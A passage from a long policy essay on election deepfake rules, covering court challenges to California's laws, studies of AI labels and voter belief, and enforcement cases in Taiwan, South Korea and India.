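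The same month, a judge struck down AB 2655 for a different reason. He held that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. X, Elon Musk's company, was among the challengers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The judge did not rule on the free speech arguments, according to Legal Newsline, so the decision does not address whether removal duties in general violate free expression. A country without an equivalent of Section 230 can learn little from it.

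California appealed in September 2025. It filed its opening brief in January 2026 and the challengers answered in March, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, the case page of HLLI, the public-interest firm that represents Kohls. The Ninth Circuit had not ruled by the start of October 2026 and could still revive either law.

The AB 2839 ruling is a problem for supporters of deception-based rules as well as for those who favour labels, because the law targeted deceptive material. Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, told The Washington Times (2024) that the judge seemed sceptical of restricting even knowing falsehoods in campaigns. If that view prevails, a law modelled on Article 51-3 could also be vulnerable in US courts. Taiwan borrowed much of its free speech doctrine from the United States, but nobody has yet challenged Article 51-3 in court.

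A narrower law might survive. Jeff Kosseff, another legal scholar, agreed with Mendez that the best remedy for election deepfakes is more speech. But he told Belanger that the US Supreme Court had suggested states might be able to regulate false information about the mechanics of voting. The Biden call arguably comes close to this kind of falsehood, since it told people to stay away from the polls. A fake announcement that a candidate has withdrawn is similar, because it concerns what voters can do with their ballot, and officials can check it against the list of candidates. A law limited to such fakes would have covered the forged boycott call and the Bangladeshi videos, but not the supposed recording of Ko or the drug video of Shen.

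### Seventy-eight election deepfakes

The best-known evidence that AI does not need its own rule comes from *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, examined every case that the magazine Wired had collected from elections around the world in 2024. They asked whether each maker had meant to deceive people and what similar content would have cost without AI.

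Of the 78 cases, 39 involved no deceptive intent. The most common kind, with 19 cases, was material meant to improve a campaign. In one case that resembled Mira Tan's video, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone to read out his typed messages at meetings with voters. The other 39 were deceptive, but Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that imitating any of them with a voice actor, a video editor or a Photoshop expert would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. In India, somebody cut the word "not" out of a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his rival's victory. One video in Wired's collection turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

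They concluded that spreading a lie and getting people to believe it had always been harder than making one. People mostly accept lies that suit what they already think, and cheaper fakes compete for the same audience.

The figures are for 2024 and depend on the pair's judgement of what each maker intended, and on cases that journalists had noticed. The cost estimate also leaves out the risk that a voice actor will refuse to impersonate a candidate or will tell the police later, which software does not do. A forger who wants a clip out within the hour may not find an actor in time.

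Later evidence has weakened the claim that AI fakes are rare. Kapoor and Narayanan noted that in Bangladesh in 2024, fakes made with ordinary editing outnumbered deepfakes by more than 20 to one. At the next election, in 2026, AI accounted for about 12% of the false claims that fact-checkers debunked. The two measures differ, but AI's share has clearly grown, as it has in India. The network in Taiwan also drew tens of millions of views. At a few hundred dollars each, its 500 videos would have cost more than $100,000 to make by hand, which a state could afford but a local party branch could not.

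Daepp and colleagues dispute the explanation, not the numbers. They say Kapoor and Narayanan, among others, put too much weight on the quality, cost and distribution of fakes. If fear of prosecution helps deter forgers, a law does some good even if, like Taiwan's, it is almost never used. But a foreign network hiding behind false accounts has little to fear from such a law.

The study's policy argument has held up better than its numbers. Most false election material still does not need AI, so a law that covers only AI will miss edits like the word cut from Gandhi's speech. Singapore avoided this gap by covering all digital manipulation, and a deception-based law could do the same.

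### Slow remedies and victims without lawyers

Both approaches take effect only after the clip is out, which is a weakness. In Taiwan, which voted on a Saturday, a candidate who found a fake on Thursday evening had to get it examined and then write to the platform. The platform could legally wait two days to act, by which time the polls had closed. Meta's 73-minute response shows that a willing company can move much faster, but that speed was voluntary. Prosecutions are slower still. They may deter later forgers, but they come too late to inform voters in the current election.

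Defenders of existing law answer that the victim can reply at once, and sometimes that works. Khan's party denied the boycott within hours, and Nigar won her seat. But a reply helps only if voters hear it. Beauty Begum, the other Bangladeshi independent, also protested but narrowly lost, though the fake may not have been the reason.

Faster removal leaves less time to check recordings. India's two-hour limit for complaints of impersonation gives platforms little choice but to delete. Taiwan could instead adopt Singapore's system of declarations, which penalises candidates who lie about a recording, and accept a declaration in place of a police examination in the last week of a campaign. In some cases, candidates could still lie with little risk, because if the police cannot prove that a video like Cheng's is fake, they may not be able to prove that it is real either.

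Cost is the easier problem to fix. Chen could bring four lawyers to a press conference, but many of Taiwan's 19,100 candidates were standing for village chief and probably had none. Existing law can place an even greater burden on victims, who may have to bring a defamation case themselves. California tried to spread the work by letting any voter sue, but this exposed everyone who reposted a clip to a lawsuit. A public service that examines suspect clips would be safer. With only 13 election cases in the whole campaign, Taiwan's police could probably have examined every clip free of charge and promised an answer within a few hours in the final week.

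## What labels do to voters and to honest speakers

A label reaches viewers with the clip itself, whereas police examinations and court cases come after the clip has spread. Labelling rules therefore look attractive, provided that labels correct the false beliefs clips would otherwise create and do little harm to candidates who use them honestly. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly on Americans, and found that labels only partly correct false beliefs and probably do some harm to honest candidates.

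### What people believe after a warning

In the hardest test, viewers learned that a video was fake before they watched it and were then asked about its subject. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) used a one-minute video in which John Carter, an invented local official, seemed to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. The video was a deepfake that replaced one actor's face with another's. Some participants first read that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", with a short explanation of "deepfake". A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

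In an experiment with 275 Americans, 86.5% of those who saw the fake without a warning judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it. The share was 47.1% among those who were warned and 10.4% in the control group, so the warning removed about half of the video's effect. A test on 223 people in Britain used a fully AI-generated video of an invented vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. The warning reduced the corresponding share from 87.5% to 56%.

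Across three experiments, about half of the people who read a warning and accepted that the video was fake still relied on the video to judge its subject guilty.

Some of the groups were small, and only 34 Americans in the larger experiment saw the fake with this warning. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that participants may have treated the confession as part of a story they had been asked to judge, as cinema audiences do. Voters also know more about a real politician than these participants knew about Carter, and they may hear a denial, so the effect in an election could be smaller.

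People seem to remember the warnings. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues, 2024), 204 people watched labelled videos of Joe Biden, some real and some fake, and later identified 93.8% of the deepfakes correctly. But a politician's reputation can suffer even when people know that a video is fake. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes experiments by Michael Hameleers and colleagues in the United States and the Netherlands, in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe the videos but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The bad feeling had mostly faded within a week, but that may be too late for a candidate if the video appears two days before a vote.

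When Clark and Lewandowsky reminded participants that deepfakes exist, the participants were no more likely to call the fake video fake, but they became less sure of Carter's guilt even when the confession was real. Wrongly flagging the real video as a deepfake cut the share who judged him guilty from 89.7% to 65.8%. A platform that mislabels a genuine recording therefore helps the politician in it escape blame, a benefit known as the liar's dividend.

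### What the wording tells people

The warning in those experiments called the video a deepfake, a word most people associate with deceit. Election rules usually require milder labels, such as "AI-Generated", and the wording changes what people infer. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some saw it with a small banner underneath.

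The "AI-Generated" banner lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations in the first experiment. If beliefs follow a bell curve, that moves the average participant from the 50th percentile to the 44th. "Manipulated" lowered belief by 0.27, almost twice as much. In the second experiment, a banner that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34, which moves the average participant to the 37th percentile. Some participants said they had not noticed the banner at first. "AI-Generated" on its own made no measurable difference to whether people said they would share the post.

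All of these images were misleading, so lower belief was the right response. But if Mira Tan's video truthfully says that she will keep the fish market open, a voter who doubts the promise because of the label has made a mistake. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found, in two experiments with 11,044 participants, that labels lowered belief in political news posts and willingness to share them even when the claims were true. *It Works When It Works* found, in two experiments with political images, that labels made people less likely to think a human had made the image but did not change whether they thought it truthful. If that result is more typical, a label on Tan's video does what its defenders want, but labels do little to make voters doubt a misleading picture.

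Labelling written arguments as AI-generated does not seem to make them less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had a language model write arguments for four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They showed the arguments to 1,601 Americans, telling some that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest nothing. Of those told that an AI was the author, 94.6% believed it. The arguments raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a margin of error of just under two points either way.

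This makes sense, because an argument is as good or bad whoever wrote it. A video of a candidate is different, because much of its force comes from viewers believing that the candidate said the words. The result may still encourage campaigns with a real argument to make. However, the arguments were about issues on which few people had firm views, and older participants were less persuaded when they thought an AI had written the text than when they thought a human had.

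### The price of being open

The best-known test of labels on political advertisements comes from New York University's Center on Technology Policy. Its lead author, Scott Brennen, described it in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Participants saw two advertisements for invented county commission candidates, either unlabelled or with the label that Michigan or Florida requires. Michigan's label says that the video "has been manipulated by technical means" and shows speech or conduct that did not occur. Florida's says that it was "created in whole or in part with the use of generative artificial intelligence".

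Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds* describes a study in which more than 1,000 people rated candidates with labelled advertisements as less trustworthy and less appealing. The labels lowered ratings for harmless uses of AI as well as deceptive ones. Brennen called the effects "pretty small", partly because many viewers had not noticed the labels.

Participants gave lower ratings to candidates of their own party and candidates with no party, but not to those of the other party, whom they already rated low. The drop among a candidate's own supporters matters because political advertisements change few minds and mainly get supporters to vote or give money. When a labelled advertisement attacked an opponent, participants trusted the attacker less and did not change their ratings of the opponent. They gave the least support to the rule most American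 states had adopted, which requires labels only on deceptive uses.

A study released in 2026 comes closer to Tan's case because it used an AI copy of the candidate's own voice and face. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants made two versions of an advertisement for an invented mayoral candidate, using the same script. One was ordinary film, and the other used AI for the candidate's voice and facial expressions. Respondents watched one version, with or without the line "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions as it played.

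Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that approval fell sharply as soon as the disclaimer appeared, but does not give the size of the drop. Approval also fell for the version that contained no AI, so respondents were evidently reacting to the disclaimer rather than to any flaw in the clone. Large type measurably lowered trust, while many viewers missed small type. People less familiar with technology reacted more strongly. The consultants have an interest in looser rules because their members make such advertisements, but the result agrees with the New York one.

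The finding about type size is awkward for labelling rules because it suggests that a more visible label both works better on voters and does more harm to candidates. India's requirement that a label cover a tenth of the screen will make voters more likely to see it, but will presumably also increase the harm to candidates.

Labels have hurt commercial advertisers less. TV Technology's *Study* reports that four kinds of AI label did not reduce the performance of well-made video advertisements among 900 Americans. Viewers probably expect some artifice in commercial advertisements and mind it less there than in political ones.

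Candidates who use AI to deceive voters may lose less support than candidates who label their use of it. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, asked more than 7,600 Americans about parties that used AI for campaign operations, for contacting voters or for deception. People disliked deception most, but parties that had practised it did not become significantly less popular, even though participants knew what the party had done. A party that hides its use of AI will often escape notice too.

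Staying silent about AI use may also hurt a candidate. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. People who thought the image was AI-made rated the news outlet about ten percentage points lower, even when the photograph was real. Labelling the AI image slightly reduced this penalty. As more voters come to suspect everything, a candidate who discloses AI use may lose less than one whom voters suspect of it, though this has been tested on newspapers, not politicians.

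Better wording might also reduce the penalty for honest speakers. Wittenberg and colleagues point to earlier research in which people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated because they assumed AI had fabricated the whole story. Voters may make the same assumption about a candidate's clip. A label such as "Mira Tan wrote and approved these words; AI generated her voice" would correct it. None of these experiments tested such a label, so nobody knows how much of the penalty it would remove, and forgers could copy it.

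### What a missing label seems to mean

Labels also affect how people see unlabelled clips, because viewers who know that some fakes are labelled may assume that a clip without a label has passed a check. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues named this the implied truth effect in 2020, after finding that warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more willing to believe false headlines without warnings. This increase in belief was about a third as large as the decrease the warnings caused. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

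Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested for the same effect in AI images. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, mostly about politics, half with real photographs and half with AI images. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images carried a label in German, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether each event had really happened, and the researchers rescaled the answers from 0 to 1. Each label lowered an image's rating by about 0.09. Seeing labels raised the ratings of unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth as much.

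That average combines real photographs and AI images. Trust in unlabelled real photographs rose by 0.024, and trust in unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, which could be chance. If this difference holds up, most of the extra trust went to the real photographs, where it was justified, but the study was too small to settle this.

Other studies disagree about whether labels make unlabelled content look more authentic. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that they did, after people had seen some labels. So did *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), which surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the European Union. CISPA, the German research institute that summarised it, says that participants relied heavily on labels and were more likely to accept unlabelled claims even when they were false. But *It Works When It Works*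 found an overall effect close to zero, because labels made later unlabelled fakes look more authentic but also made people more sceptical in general. In a real election, either effect could be stronger.

When Pennycook's team also marked true headlines as verified, the effect on unmarked headlines disappeared, presumably because people no longer took a missing label as a sign of approval.

### A thousand clips

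How much should a voter infer from a missing label? Suppose 1,000 realistic clips of politicians circulate during Tan's campaign, of which 800 are genuine recordings, 150 are AI clips the politicians approved, and 50 are forgeries. The voter cannot tell them apart by looking. Honest campaigns label some or all of their AI clips, and forgers label none of theirs.

If honest campaigns label 90% of their AI clips, 135 clips carry a label and 865 do not. The 865 are the 800 genuine recordings, 15 approved AI clips and all 50 forgeries. The chance that an unlabelled clip is a forgery is 50 in 865, or 5.8%. If campaigns label only 40%, the chance is 50 in 940, or 5.3%.

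| | No labels | 40% of honest AI clips labelled | 90% of honest AI clips labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips without a label | 1,000 | 940 | 865 |
| Share of these that are genuine recordings | 80% | 85% | 92% |
| Share of these that are forgeries | 5.0% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| Forgeries as a share of unlabelled AI clips | 25% | 36% | 77% |

As compliance with labelling rules improves, an unlabelled clip becomes more likely to be a genuine recording and also slightly more likely to be a forgery, because more of the honest AI clips are labelled while all the forgeries remain unlabelled. A voter is therefore right to infer from a missing label that a clip is probably a real recording, especially at 90% compliance, but wrong at either rate to infer that it is less likely to be a forgery. Experiments in which participants judge only whether an image looks authentic can't separate these two inferences.

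A missing label is much more useful to someone who already knows that AI made the clip, such as a fact-checker with a reliable detector. If honest campaigns label 90% of their AI clips, 50 of the 65 unlabelled AI clips are forgeries, so a missing label is good grounds for suspicion. If they label only 40%, 90 of the 140 unlabelled AI clips come from honest campaigns, and an official who treated every one as a forgery would usually be wrong.

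Only labels on the forgeries would help the ordinary voter much. If platforms found and labelled half of them, and honest campaigns labelled 90% of their clips, the share of forgeries among unlabelled clips would drop to 25 in 840, or 3%. This result depends on detection software good enough to catch that many forgeries, and on platforms not labelling many of the 800 genuine recordings.

Nobody knows the rate of compliance with labelling rules in any Asian election. The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* traced at least 19 unlabelled AI visuals on social media during India's state elections between January and April 2026. Calculating a rate would also require the number of labelled visuals.

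### Asia, other languages and sound

Most of this evidence comes from people who don't vote in Asian elections. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, by Li and Yang of Beijing Normal University, reports a randomised experiment on AI labels and misinformation, using posts that were not campaign material. The labels had no significant effect on whether people thought the messages accurate or credible, or wanted to share them. A study by Nanyang Technological University in Singapore covered 8,070 people in seven Asian countries and the United States, including voters in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines. Sharon (2025), in *Singapore*, reports its finding that people who had seen a deepfake several times were more likely to believe its claim, but the study did not test labels. There appears to be no published experiment on AI labels in an Indian,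 Pakistani, Philippine, Japanese or South Korean campaign.

The evidence from India is anecdotal. The Congress party's AI video of Narendra Modi and his late mother, posted in September 2025, carried an "AI generated" label, and the BJP complained to the Election Commission anyway. Eurac Research's *Simulated Inclusion* doubts that many Indian voters fully understand such a label. It may be right, but the complaint is poor evidence for it. The BJP objected that the video exploited a dead woman, and understanding the label would not have answered that objection.

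A more serious gap is that there seem to be no experiments on labels for cloned voices alone. Every experiment described here used text, still images or video. Several of the best-known clips in Asian campaigns were audio, and results for on-screen captions may not hold for a spoken notice.

The test would be cheap. A call centre could use a candidate's authorised voice clone to phone a few thousand volunteers in Hindi or Telugu, and open half the calls with a notice that the voice is cloned. A survey the next day could ask volunteers whether they thought the candidate had phoned them personally and whether they still liked the candidate.

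## Who bears the cost of broad rules

Labels reduce supporters' trust in honest candidates. Bans, deletion requests and broad criminal laws can lead to people having their videos taken down or being visited by the police. The evidence for these more serious harms comes mostly from individual cases, and both sides of the argument tend to treat feared harms as proven.

### Newcomers in South Korea

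South Korea's rules favour sitting legislators over challengers. The 90-day ban on deepfakes covers only campaigning, so the National Election Commission lets legislators, including local councillors, use them during that period in reports on their own work. But if anybody else uses a deepfake to publicise the same work, the commission treats it as campaigning for the legislator, which the ban makes a crime.

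Suppose a councillor helped to get a bridge built. Two months before the vote, she can legally post a realistic avatar of herself explaining how she secured the money. Her challenger wants the same votes but has never held a seat, so he has no work in office to report. If he posts an avatar explaining why the town needs a different bridge, he is almost certainly campaigning, and therefore breaking the law.

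The ban still applies if a legislator uses the report as a pretext for campaigning. The report must also comply with the rest of the election law, including the rules against false statements about candidates and the restrictions on displays and printed matter in the last 120 days. Article 111 also bars legislators from reporting on their work during the last 90 days, except on the internet, by email or by text message. This narrows the allowance but leaves open the channels where a deepfake is most useful.

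Another exception lets contenders for a party's nomination use deepfakes in the forms of primary campaigning that the law lists, such as mailed leaflets and joint speech meetings. Independents don't benefit because they have no primary.

The timing of the ban is also awkward for newcomers. Before the official campaign, they can register as preliminary candidates, which lets them open an office and hand out name cards. In 2026 people running for governor could register from 3 February, 30 days before the ban began on 5 March. Candidates for city mayor and city council could register 13 days before the ban, and those in rural counties only from 22 March, when it was already in force. All of them could post labelled clips online before the ban without registering, but few voters would have been paying attention that early.

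The effect of this unequal treatment on elections is unknown. There seems to be no count of the legislators who used the allowance, and nobody has identified a newcomer who lost because of it. The commission had little choice, because lawmakers wrote the ban to cover campaigning, and reporting to constituents is part of a legislator's job. Still, the result is odd in a country whose Constitutional Court has defended campaign limits as protection for newcomers. Parliament could remove the difference by forbidding deepfakes in these reports for the same 90 days.

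### A president's voice and a police visit

The best-documented harm to a satirist followed Wei Chun-yu's parody of President Lai in Taiwan. In the summer of 2026 a manufacturer found too much benzopyrene, which causes cancer, in its soybean oil. On 24 July Wei, a former head of new media for the opposition Kuomintang (KMT), released the video to promote a protest the next day against the government's handling of the contamination. The video's narrator is a character representing benzopyrene, who speaks in a voice like Lai's.

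On the afternoon of the protest, two police officers went to Wei's home. He had already left, so they spoke to his father. Up Media's *Criminal Investigation Bureau calls over "You Can't Get Rid of Oil"* (2026) gives both accounts of the visit. Wei said the police were polite and told him they were suggesting he consider removing the video, not demanding it. His father, who had lived under martial law, asked them what authority they had, and later told his son that this was just like the old days. The Criminal Investigation Bureau said it was checking a complaint that the video contained an AI copy of the president's voice. It denied asking for the video's removal or restricting anyone's freedom of speech.

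These accounts are closer than the later quarrel suggests, since Wei did not claim that the police had given him an order. But few people would feel free to ignore a suggestion from two officers at the front door. Wei also pointed out that the police came the day after his video appeared, while officials had still not fully recalled the foods made with the oil a month after the manufacturer's report. He offered to take the video down if the president or the premier personally asked him to.

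The ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) said in a statement that the police had lawfully "notified" Wei to remove the video (Taiwanhot, *DPP attacks opposition's double standard*, 2026), but the police denied this. The party's main argument was about consent. It said that creativity is no crime but that copying somebody's voice without permission is forgery, and that by the KMT's logic a fraudster could clone a voice and call it free speech.

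Chen I-hsin, the KMT's head of communications, answered that the video was political satire and unlikely to fool anyone. He asked whether the police had finished their forensic analysis before visiting the maker, according to Taiwanhot's *KMT warns of a chilling effect* (2026). They probably had not, because the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1647* records that they confirmed only later that the voice was AI-generated. The police could reasonably reply that visiting the maker is one way to establish whether a voice is AI-generated.

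Taipei prosecutors opened a case on 28 July for forging a "quasi-private document" but had not named a suspect, according to Newtalk's *Chiang Wan-an* (2026). Taiwanese law treats a recording as a kind of document, and forging one carries up to five years in prison if it could harm the public or another person. The case may therefore depend on whether listeners could think Lai was speaking. Chiang Wan-an, the KMT mayor of Taipei, said ordinary people would not. He also said he had asked Wei's team to make the video and that the government should come after him instead.

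The DPP and KMT then used the same law against each other. Huang Wei-che, the DPP mayor of Tainan, played four recordings of Chiang's voice at a press conference on 31 July, three of them AI fakes, SET News reported. Three days later a DPP candidate for Taipei's city council filed a complaint against Chiang for commissioning Wei's video, and a KMT councillor filed one against Huang, according to Central News Agency's *Blue and green camps file complaints over AI deepfakes* (2026). Huang had told his audience what they were hearing, and presumably meant to show the KMT how it felt to be imitated. If the offence also covers his demonstration, it is too broad.

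The police visit and the criminal case are actual harms, while the "chilling effect" that Chen warned of is so far only a fear. Wei's team released a second video within days, mocking the police visit, and Lin found the first one still online on 1 October. But Wei had a mayor's support, and his party had offered him lawyers. A student who made the same video would have neither, and if she deleted it after a similar visit, the public would probably never know.

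Article 51-3, the special election law, did not apply because Lai was not a candidate. Police and prosecutors instead used an old offence unrelated to AI to investigate a satirist. A narrow deepfake law with a clear exception for parody might have protected Wei better than existing law, which opponents of a special deepfake rule often say is enough.

### A president's confession and a prime minister's dream

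In February 2024, seven weeks before South Korea's general election, a 46-second video on TikTok and other sites appeared to show President Yoon Suk Yeol admitting that his government was incompetent and corrupt. Somebody had cut up and rearranged a television speech from his 2022 campaign in which he attacked his opponents in similar words. The original post described the speech as imaginary. At the request of the police, the Korea Communications Standards Commission, which oversees online content, decided on 23 February to have 23 copies blocked as likely to cause social disorder. The police also investigated the video for defamation.

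The ban on deepfakes was by then almost four weeks old, but it did not cover the video, because the maker had apparently used ordinary editing and not AI. The presidential office denied that the video was satire and said that copies were circulating without the word "imaginary". That was a fair objection to those copies, but few adults can have believed for long that a president was really confessing to ruining the country. The authorities could have left the original up and acted only against the copies that omitted the word.

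The blocked posts are a real loss. The head of the government fairly clearly benefited, since the video mocked him. This does not prove that anyone in his office ordered the blocking, but officials who decide such cases know whom they might annoy.

In India, the Congress party's Bihar branch posted a 36-second AI video in September 2025, about two months before the state voted. In it, Narendra Modi dreams that his late mother scolds him for using her name in politics. The video carried an AI label, but Delhi Police opened a case after a BJP complaint. On 17 September the Patna High Court, hearing a citizen's petition, told Congress to take the video down while the case continued.

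Congress said that it meant no disrespect and that a mother was entitled to correct her son. The BJP's objection had some force, because Modi's mother was not a politician and could not answer. But Modi had often spoken of her in public, and the video was about his use of her memory. The video was labelled and obviously showed a dream, so it was unlikely to deceive voters, and the order protected dignity rather than voters. Congress lost one campaign video but could still make the same criticism in words. The order may do more harm to people with less money, who now know that a correct label will not keep them out of court.

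Politicians' tolerance of AI videos also depends on the target. According to Waghre, in May 2024 Modi called an AI video of himself dancing a "delight" and praised such creativity at the height of an election. Police in Kolkata had just threatened people who shared a similar video of Mamata Banerjee, the chief minister of West Bengal, which the police called "offensive, malicious, and inciting". Banerjee's party opposed Modi's BJP, so the BJP's opponents are not the only people with reason to worry about the police.

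### The Maharashtra recordings

A broad rule does more damage if officials apply it to only one side. The most serious Indian example comes from the state of Maharashtra, which voted on 20 November 2024. Late the previous evening, the BJP's official account posted what it called leaked phone conversations, which seemed to implicate several people, including a politician from a rival party, in a financial scandal. Supriya Sule, an opposition member of parliament, said the voice attributed to her was not hers.

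Waghre reports that analyses by BOOM and Logically Facts suggested at least three of the clips were AI-generated. He found no public evidence that the Election Commission had acted on them. The posts were still up in January 2026, despite the commission's three-hour removal rule. Neither of the two advisories that followed mentioned the incident directly.

This was about as clear a case as a regulator can expect. The clips appeared during the silence period before the vote, on a known account belonging to a party that had received the commission's instructions. The commission might have acted privately, or might have doubted the fact-checkers' findings, since detection tools make mistakes. In either case, it could have ended the suspicion by saying so.

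The Election Commission of India was much more active in the 2026 state elections, when officials acted on 11,000 posts. Not all of these were AI content. According to the commission's press note, they included "false narratives" about the voting process or machinery.

That category is delicate for the commission to police, because Congress accuses it of letting irregular voter rolls favour the BJP and critics have long questioned the security of the voting machines. Some of the false narratives were probably harmful lies, such as a wrong polling date, but others may have been criticism of the commission, which was deciding what was false. The press note contains no examples or breakdown by party, so outsiders cannot tell which were which.

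According to the same note, people filed 323,099 complaints through the commission's app in five weeks, and officials resolved about 96% of them within 100 minutes. Most of these were presumably about matters such as illegal posters, which are easier to judge than a recording. But a commission that can handle so many complaints so quickly could not easily blame a lack of staff for leaving the Maharashtra clips online for more than a year.

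One unpunished case does not prove a pattern, but Waghre adds that few, if any, of the AI images and videos that official BJP accounts posted in 2025 to demonise Muslims and Congress leaders carried the required labels. Testing for bias would require comparing how often officials act on similar posts from the BJP and its opponents, and the commission has not published the data needed to do that. Without it, uneven enforcement in India remains a well-founded suspicion, supported by at least one documented failure.

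### Posts that should have stayed up

Ordinary supporters also lose out when South Korea's election commission has their posts deleted, though the loss is often small. Nobody has established how many of the 10,000 or more items the commission reported to platforms before the 2026 vote were legal.

A case from an earlier election shows that the commission can get this wrong. On 13 April 2020, two days before a general election, the Daejeon election commission asked the operator of an online forum for women to delete three posts, none of which involved AI. It said the posts broke Article 110(2) of the election law, which forbids campaigners to publicly insult a sex or a region in connection with a party, a candidate or a candidate's close family. The operator sued and lost in the Daejeon High Court.

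The Supreme Court reversed that result on 11 December 2025. The High Court had thought it enough that the insult had some connection with a party or candidate. The Supreme Court required the content of the insult to concern the party or candidate directly, so that it could affect the election. It also repeated that campaigning means active, planned conduct whose aim of getting someone elected or defeated is objectively apparent, whatever the writer privately wanted.

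None of the three posts met the test. The first urged people to vote for right-wing parties, which was campaigning, but the writer aimed its crude insults about men at speakers in videos she or he had shared. In the second, the writer attacked journalists for singling out two women from a long list of candidates with criminal records. The third expressed anger at an unknown man who had thrown a stone at a woman helping a candidate campaign. The court found that the second and third posts were not campaigning. It held that the commission had no valid ground for its request and sent the case back to the High Court.

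The judgment is about one article of the election law and does not mention deepfakes, but it matters to people whose fan posts are deleted. The court treated a deletion "request" as an official act that it could review and find unlawful, so the commission cannot defend itself by saying that it only asked. The definition of campaigning also applies to the deepfake ban, so a supporter who makes a flattering picture of a politician shopping in a market could argue that it was not a planned attempt to get him elected. If a court agreed, the ban would not cover the picture.

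The supporter could wait years for a ruling. Nearly five years and eight months passed between the Daejeon request and the Supreme Court's decision, during which South Korea held two presidential elections and another general election. The person who sued was the website's operator, not one of the writers. Someone whose picture disappears from Instagram is unlikely to hire a lawyer over it, and the platform has little reason to do so either. The small number of lawsuits is therefore a poor measure of how many mistakes are made.

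In a 2011 decision that the election commission quotes in its casebook, the Constitutional Court said the law should actively encourage ordinary voters to express political opinions online because wider participation improves public debate. Many people now take part through fan pictures, even if these are not a high form of debate. The commission could respect this principle better by first asking supporters to add a label and requesting deletion only if they refuse, although the present law does not accept a label during the ban.

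Broad rules also burden campaigns, because a candidate who planned to use an avatar must film every video or write text instead. Politicians complain of losing a cheap tool, but Korea JoongAng Daily gives no figures for the savings, and filming on a phone is also cheap. The burden is greatest for candidates who are too ill to film or have no staff to answer voters' questions.

### Weak candidates as victims

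A strong argument for broad rules is that fakes also hurt weak candidates, who have the least means to answer them. Abdullah Nahid Nigar and Beauty Begum, the women in Bangladesh whose faked withdrawal announcements spread on polling day, were both independents. A national party has a press office that can get a denial on the evening news, while an independent may have to rely on a Facebook page with fewer followers than the fake has viewers.

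A broad ban helps such people in a way that a law relying on complaints does not. South Korea's commission searches for illegal material itself and can have a clip deleted before the candidate has heard of it, so the candidate doesn't need a lawyer or a forensic report. For a first-time candidate for a village council, that protection could matter far more than the right to publish an avatar.

Taiwan's opposition has used the law as well. ETtoday's *Not the first case* (2026) reports that Ko Wen-je, the former leader of the small Taiwan People's Party, and Lu Ming-che, a KMT legislator, both went to the authorities over AI imitations of their voices. In March 2026 the police arrested a man in one such case. The DPP used these cases to accuse its critics of a double standard.

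The accusation is only partly fair. Somebody sent the 2023 Ko recording to journalists as a genuine leak, and Li describes nothing in it that would have shown them it was fake. Wei's narrator, by contrast, says in his first sentence that he is a chemical. A person can consistently want the police to pursue the Ko recording and leave Wei's video alone. The KMT did not always make this distinction, and some of its politicians spoke as if any investigation were persecution. But the DPP also ignored the difference when it argued that using a voice without permission was enough to make the video a crime.

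The reply is therefore a good reason to search for deceptive fakes on behalf of candidates who cannot do it themselves. It is a weaker reason to delete harmless pictures, because dealing with a fan's post takes officials' time away from looking for the next forged withdrawal announcement. It also does not justify an exception for sitting legislators, because the independent who most needs protection from a forged video is not allowed to post an avatar of her own, while the councillor she is running against can use one to report on the bridge.

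## The same seven cases under six rules, and how authorisation could be proved

South Korea's ban protects an independent candidate from forged videos, but it also stops her from posting an avatar of herself. Other governments in Asia have chosen different rules, which are easiest to compare by applying them all to the same clips.

The seven clips resemble real cases. A jailed party leader who is on the ballot asks for votes through a captioned clone of his voice and face. Somebody forges an audio message in which the same leader calls for a boycott. A candidate with little money has his own voice and lips dubbed into a language he doesn't speak. A party shows a realistic, labelled avatar of its dead founder endorsing its candidates. A satirist makes a cancer-causing chemical talk in the voice of the president, who is not standing. A candidate who has lost her voice types a speech, and an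 avatar delivers it in a clone of her old voice. A supporter, without asking his favourite candidate, makes a realistic video of her visiting flood victims, which she never did.

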